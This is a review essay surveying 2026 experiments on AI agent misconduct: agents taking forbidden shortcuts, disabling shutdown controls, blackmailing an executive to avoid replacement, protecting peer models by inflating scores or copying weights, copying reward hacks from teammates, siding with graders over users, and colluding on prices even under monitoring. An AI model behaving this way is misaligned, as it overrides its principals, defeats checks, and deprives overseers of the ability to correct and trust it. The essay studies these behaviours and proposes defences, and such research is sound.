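Convergent drives should lead an agent to avoid more than just shutdown. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) put ten models in realistic office situations where a forbidden shortcut would help. In one, a team's budget for cloud services is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, the agent can use someone else's privileged account, disable a shutdown control, or leave hidden notes for future sessions.

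Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers also varied the situation to see what mattered:

- When they blocked the approved way of finishing the task, the rate rose from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent.
- When the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both permitted and useful.
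- Raising the stakes of the task made no difference, and adding language about the agent's existence made almost none.

The second result is good evidence that models take these actions partly because the actions are useful. That is the central idea of instrumental convergence, at least within a single task. But most of the models that took a shortcut had tried the approved route first, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. They warn that the behaviour does not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis by itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a report of a similar pattern, in which agents playing a strong chess program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially when the instructions said they could not win by normal play.

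In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 trials in which the approved route was blocked. Either giving them an official way to report that they were stuck or reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4. A designer might therefore prevent some misconduct by giving an agent an acceptable way to fail, without changing any penalty.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured five kinds of power-seeking in seven models that worked as system administrators: self-preservation, greater autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment, and concealment. For example, a model asked to create an account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access. AI judges read the records of 2,800 tasks but flagged too many cases, so the researchers used human ratings to correct the results. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across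 the models. The judges caught every case when the instructions openly encouraged power-seeking, so the low rates are probably not due to missed cases.

Azarm and colleagues found more cheating on tests and more resistance to goal changes than power-seeking. They classify this resistance separately from power-seeking, but keeping one's goals unchanged is also one of the convergent drives.

The low rates in both benchmarks would not reassure someone who ran an agent a million times a day. Misconduct also occurs outside experiments. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, the company's agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Still, these models mostly do the task, and occasionally do something forbidden to finish it. A designer who read the instrumental convergence thesis as predicting constant attempts to gain power would have predicted their behavior poorly.

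### Drives that come from stories

A model might also resist shutdown because its training text describes AIs that do. That text includes science fiction about rebellious machines and technical papers about AI risk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training several fairly small models from scratch and changing only the material about AI. They then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned and would help with many goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

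| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data. Tice and colleagues conclude that talk about AI can be self-fulfilling, but their evidence is much stronger for good examples than for bad ones. The model trained on bad examples chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence of a strong drive because random choice would give 50 per cent. The bad examples also had no effect on situations they did not cover. After further training in helpfulness and safety, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better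 than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples kept their advantage. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, 9 per cent of choices were misaligned with the good examples, compared with 34 per cent without them.

These experiments don't show what causes the behaviour of the largest models, but an earlier test by Anthropic is easier to explain as copying than as reasoning from a goal. Each model read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. In one version, the models had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about its goal would have had little reason to resist a successor that shared it, unless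 it doubted the emails, as some models did. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from each of three possible causes: a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

The difference matters for checks because a drive copied from training text does not necessarily follow the agent's interests. A designer could remove the motive that Omohundro's chess robot has to resist shutdown by guaranteeing that another robot would play just as well in its place. The same guarantee might have no effect on a model that resists because AIs in stories resist. Such a model could respond to a fine or a promise in whatever way fits its training text, and the convergent drives would be a poor guide to its response. However, its developer can change the text it is trained on.

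### Working for the grader

Training may also teach a model to seek approval. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the influence of what a model's developer wants from that of what its grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish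 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If they behaved alike, their beliefs about the grader had not affected what they did.

The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. In 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the result shows what one kind of training can produce and may not apply to the models people use.

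In one respect, a model that seeks a grader's approval is an ideal subject for checks, and Redwood Research's plan to satisfy an AI that wants high scores depends on finding such a model. But the model follows the grader's mistaken judgments as closely as its sound ones, so a flawed check would teach it which misconduct goes unpunished. When it believes nothing is grading it, its desire for approval gives it no reason to behave well.

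Højmark and colleagues also distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second model has a convergent drive and will stop cooperating once the graders can no longer affect what it cares about. Their method does not tell the two apart, though a designer would need to know which kind of model they were testing.

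### A cheat that teammates can see

Using one AI to check another also depends on how agents treat each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code had a wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault.

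When agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Agents that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for agents that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat produced most of the increase.

The agents defeated a check that was meant to stop them, but there is little sign that they agreed to do so, as collusion would require. No agent gained anything from another's cheating, and none had made a promise. When a cheater used the team chat to recommend its method, the others cheated no more than before. In one experiment the cheat was an anonymous piece of code, and crediting it to a teammate made no difference.

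Vaid offers two better explanations. First, agents may take acceptance as permission. Lone agents who had seen no cheat but had read that code passing the tests would be accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Second, the record gives agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after the check had rejected it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

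Imitation is in some ways harder to prevent than a conspiracy, because splitting the rewards or raising each agent's doubts about its partners would not help if no agent relies on a partner. Punishing one agent as an example did not help much either. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. This is a weak test of deterrence because the note did not say what the penalty was, but an official would probably have taken more notice of it.

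The experiments also suggest some remedies. When the record contained no verdict, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but hardly at all to a new agent given only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Every agent followed the rule on the next problem. A designer can therefore keep verdicts out of shared records until a second check has confirmed them, and restart agents often. Drexler's advice to restrict communication would also help, though he meant it for agents that plot.

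Imitation also undermines the protection that many independent auditors would give. If auditors can read each other's verdicts, all the others may repeat the first one's mistake.

Some agents supported the check. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, without being offered a reward. Like Hume's House of Commons, a team of AIs may depend on a few members whose honesty does not come from incentives. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may change with the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

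### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

An AI auditor would be unreliable if it protected the AIs it was meant to check. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect another AI. They asked models either to assess the other AI's work, knowing that a bad assessment would lead to its shutdown, or to tidy a server that held its weights. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by raising its scores, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another machine. In some conditions they did so up to 99 per cent of the time. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other AI.

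One model seemed more inclined to preserve itself when another AI was present. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre behind the study, reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time in that situation and rarely did so alone. The newsletter uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and makes no claim about genuine intent.

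The convergent drives do not obviously predict that one model would protect another, since the protector gains no electricity or influence in return, at least within the test. Models protected another AI more when the two had worked well together, which might suggest an exchange of favours, but they also protected AIs that had been uncooperative.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, makes an alliance of AIs seem a less likely explanation. The researchers repeated the main experiments on five models and found the same effect, though its size differed considerably for one of them. They then replaced the AI under assessment with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. Yudkowsky's alliance and Grace's warning both involve AIs distinguishing sharply between humans and machines, which these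 models did not seem to do.

This is still a problem for oversight, since an auditor that spares every agent is no better than one that spares only its own kind. It is easier to work on, though, because a designer can keep an auditor from learning what will happen to the agent it assesses or from building a history with it. The replication did not establish what causes the behaviour. The replication paper also mentions a recent incident outside the invented office scenarios, in which OpenAI's internal agents formed an unsanctioned group and took unauthorised actions to help each other.

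### Sellers that keep prices high

The best evidence of something like bargaining comes from simulated markets in which two language models set prices for rival sellers, and each can profit in the short run by undercutting the other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an influential 2024 study by Fish and colleagues, in which such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination to them.

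*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports evidence suggesting that pricing agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation. When prices do fall, the pattern resembles punishment. This reasoning is close to that in Thompson's repeated game, and patience matters here too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents raised prices by 22 per cent when running on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 per cent when running on a newer commercial model. When agents running on the newer model cared only about the near future, prices fell by 29 per cent.

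Designers of checks need agents that respond to incentives, and these agents do, but market incentives reward collusion, and several simple remedies work poorly. Pairing a large model with a small one did not meaningfully deter collusion, because the small one tended to follow the large one's lead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* likewise reports that mixing different models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Drexler's conditions also require opposed goals, but two sellers with different software both want profit.

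Warnings also have little effect. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that someone was monitoring their behaviour or reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly. One agent colluded more after learning that its reasoning was being monitored, with no noticeable change in what it wrote. The evidence on outright bans is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that agents were sensitive to instructions in plain language, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study in which a ban in the prompt failed and an enforcement mechanism succeeded. The second result favours the approach of Pierucci and colleagues, who want to use penalties where instructions fail.

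But penalties may come too late to stop collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a game in which a reward for accepting work, combined with a rule that nobody could satisfy, led agents to accept each other's faulty work. They continued after the researchers removed the reward, because what had begun as a response to incentives had become a convention. Replacing one agent while the reward remained did not end the collusion either, because the remaining agents kept up the habit and it formed again with the newcomer. Removing the original cause did work. Once the agents learned that they could satisfy the rule by sending complete logs, they accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This was a single game, and the researchers have not yet established whether price-fixing is equally persistent.

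### More capable agents

All these experiments involve models with almost no prospect of escaping human control. Even an agent with an insatiable goal does best to obey when it has almost no chance of succeeding, so its good behaviour does not show what it would do with a 20 per cent chance. Researchers can simulate a better opportunity, but the test works only if the agent believes the opportunity is real.

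More capable models may also be harder to fool with a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear cases among 1,680 in which a model wrote that it might be in a test, but their count misses any unwritten suspicions. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise a test built from real developers' conversations than one built from a benchmark. More realistic tests help, but an agent that behaves well to avoid modification would also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested.

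The trends across models are also inconsistent, so extending any one of them to future systems would be guesswork. In the Palisade tests, the most capable models resisted shutdown most, and o3 sided more with the grader as its training went on. But in the Qwen family, the smaller models were more likely to protect other agents from shutdown. Asking models to reason for longer made one Gemini model more protective of other agents, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

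The tests of shutdown and power-seeking also leave out the rewards that the case for governable agents relies on. None gave a model property it could lose or wages it could spend on its own projects, and the tasks ended too quickly for reputation to matter. Testing Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs something to lose, for instance, would require an experiment in which agents own things long enough to plan around them.
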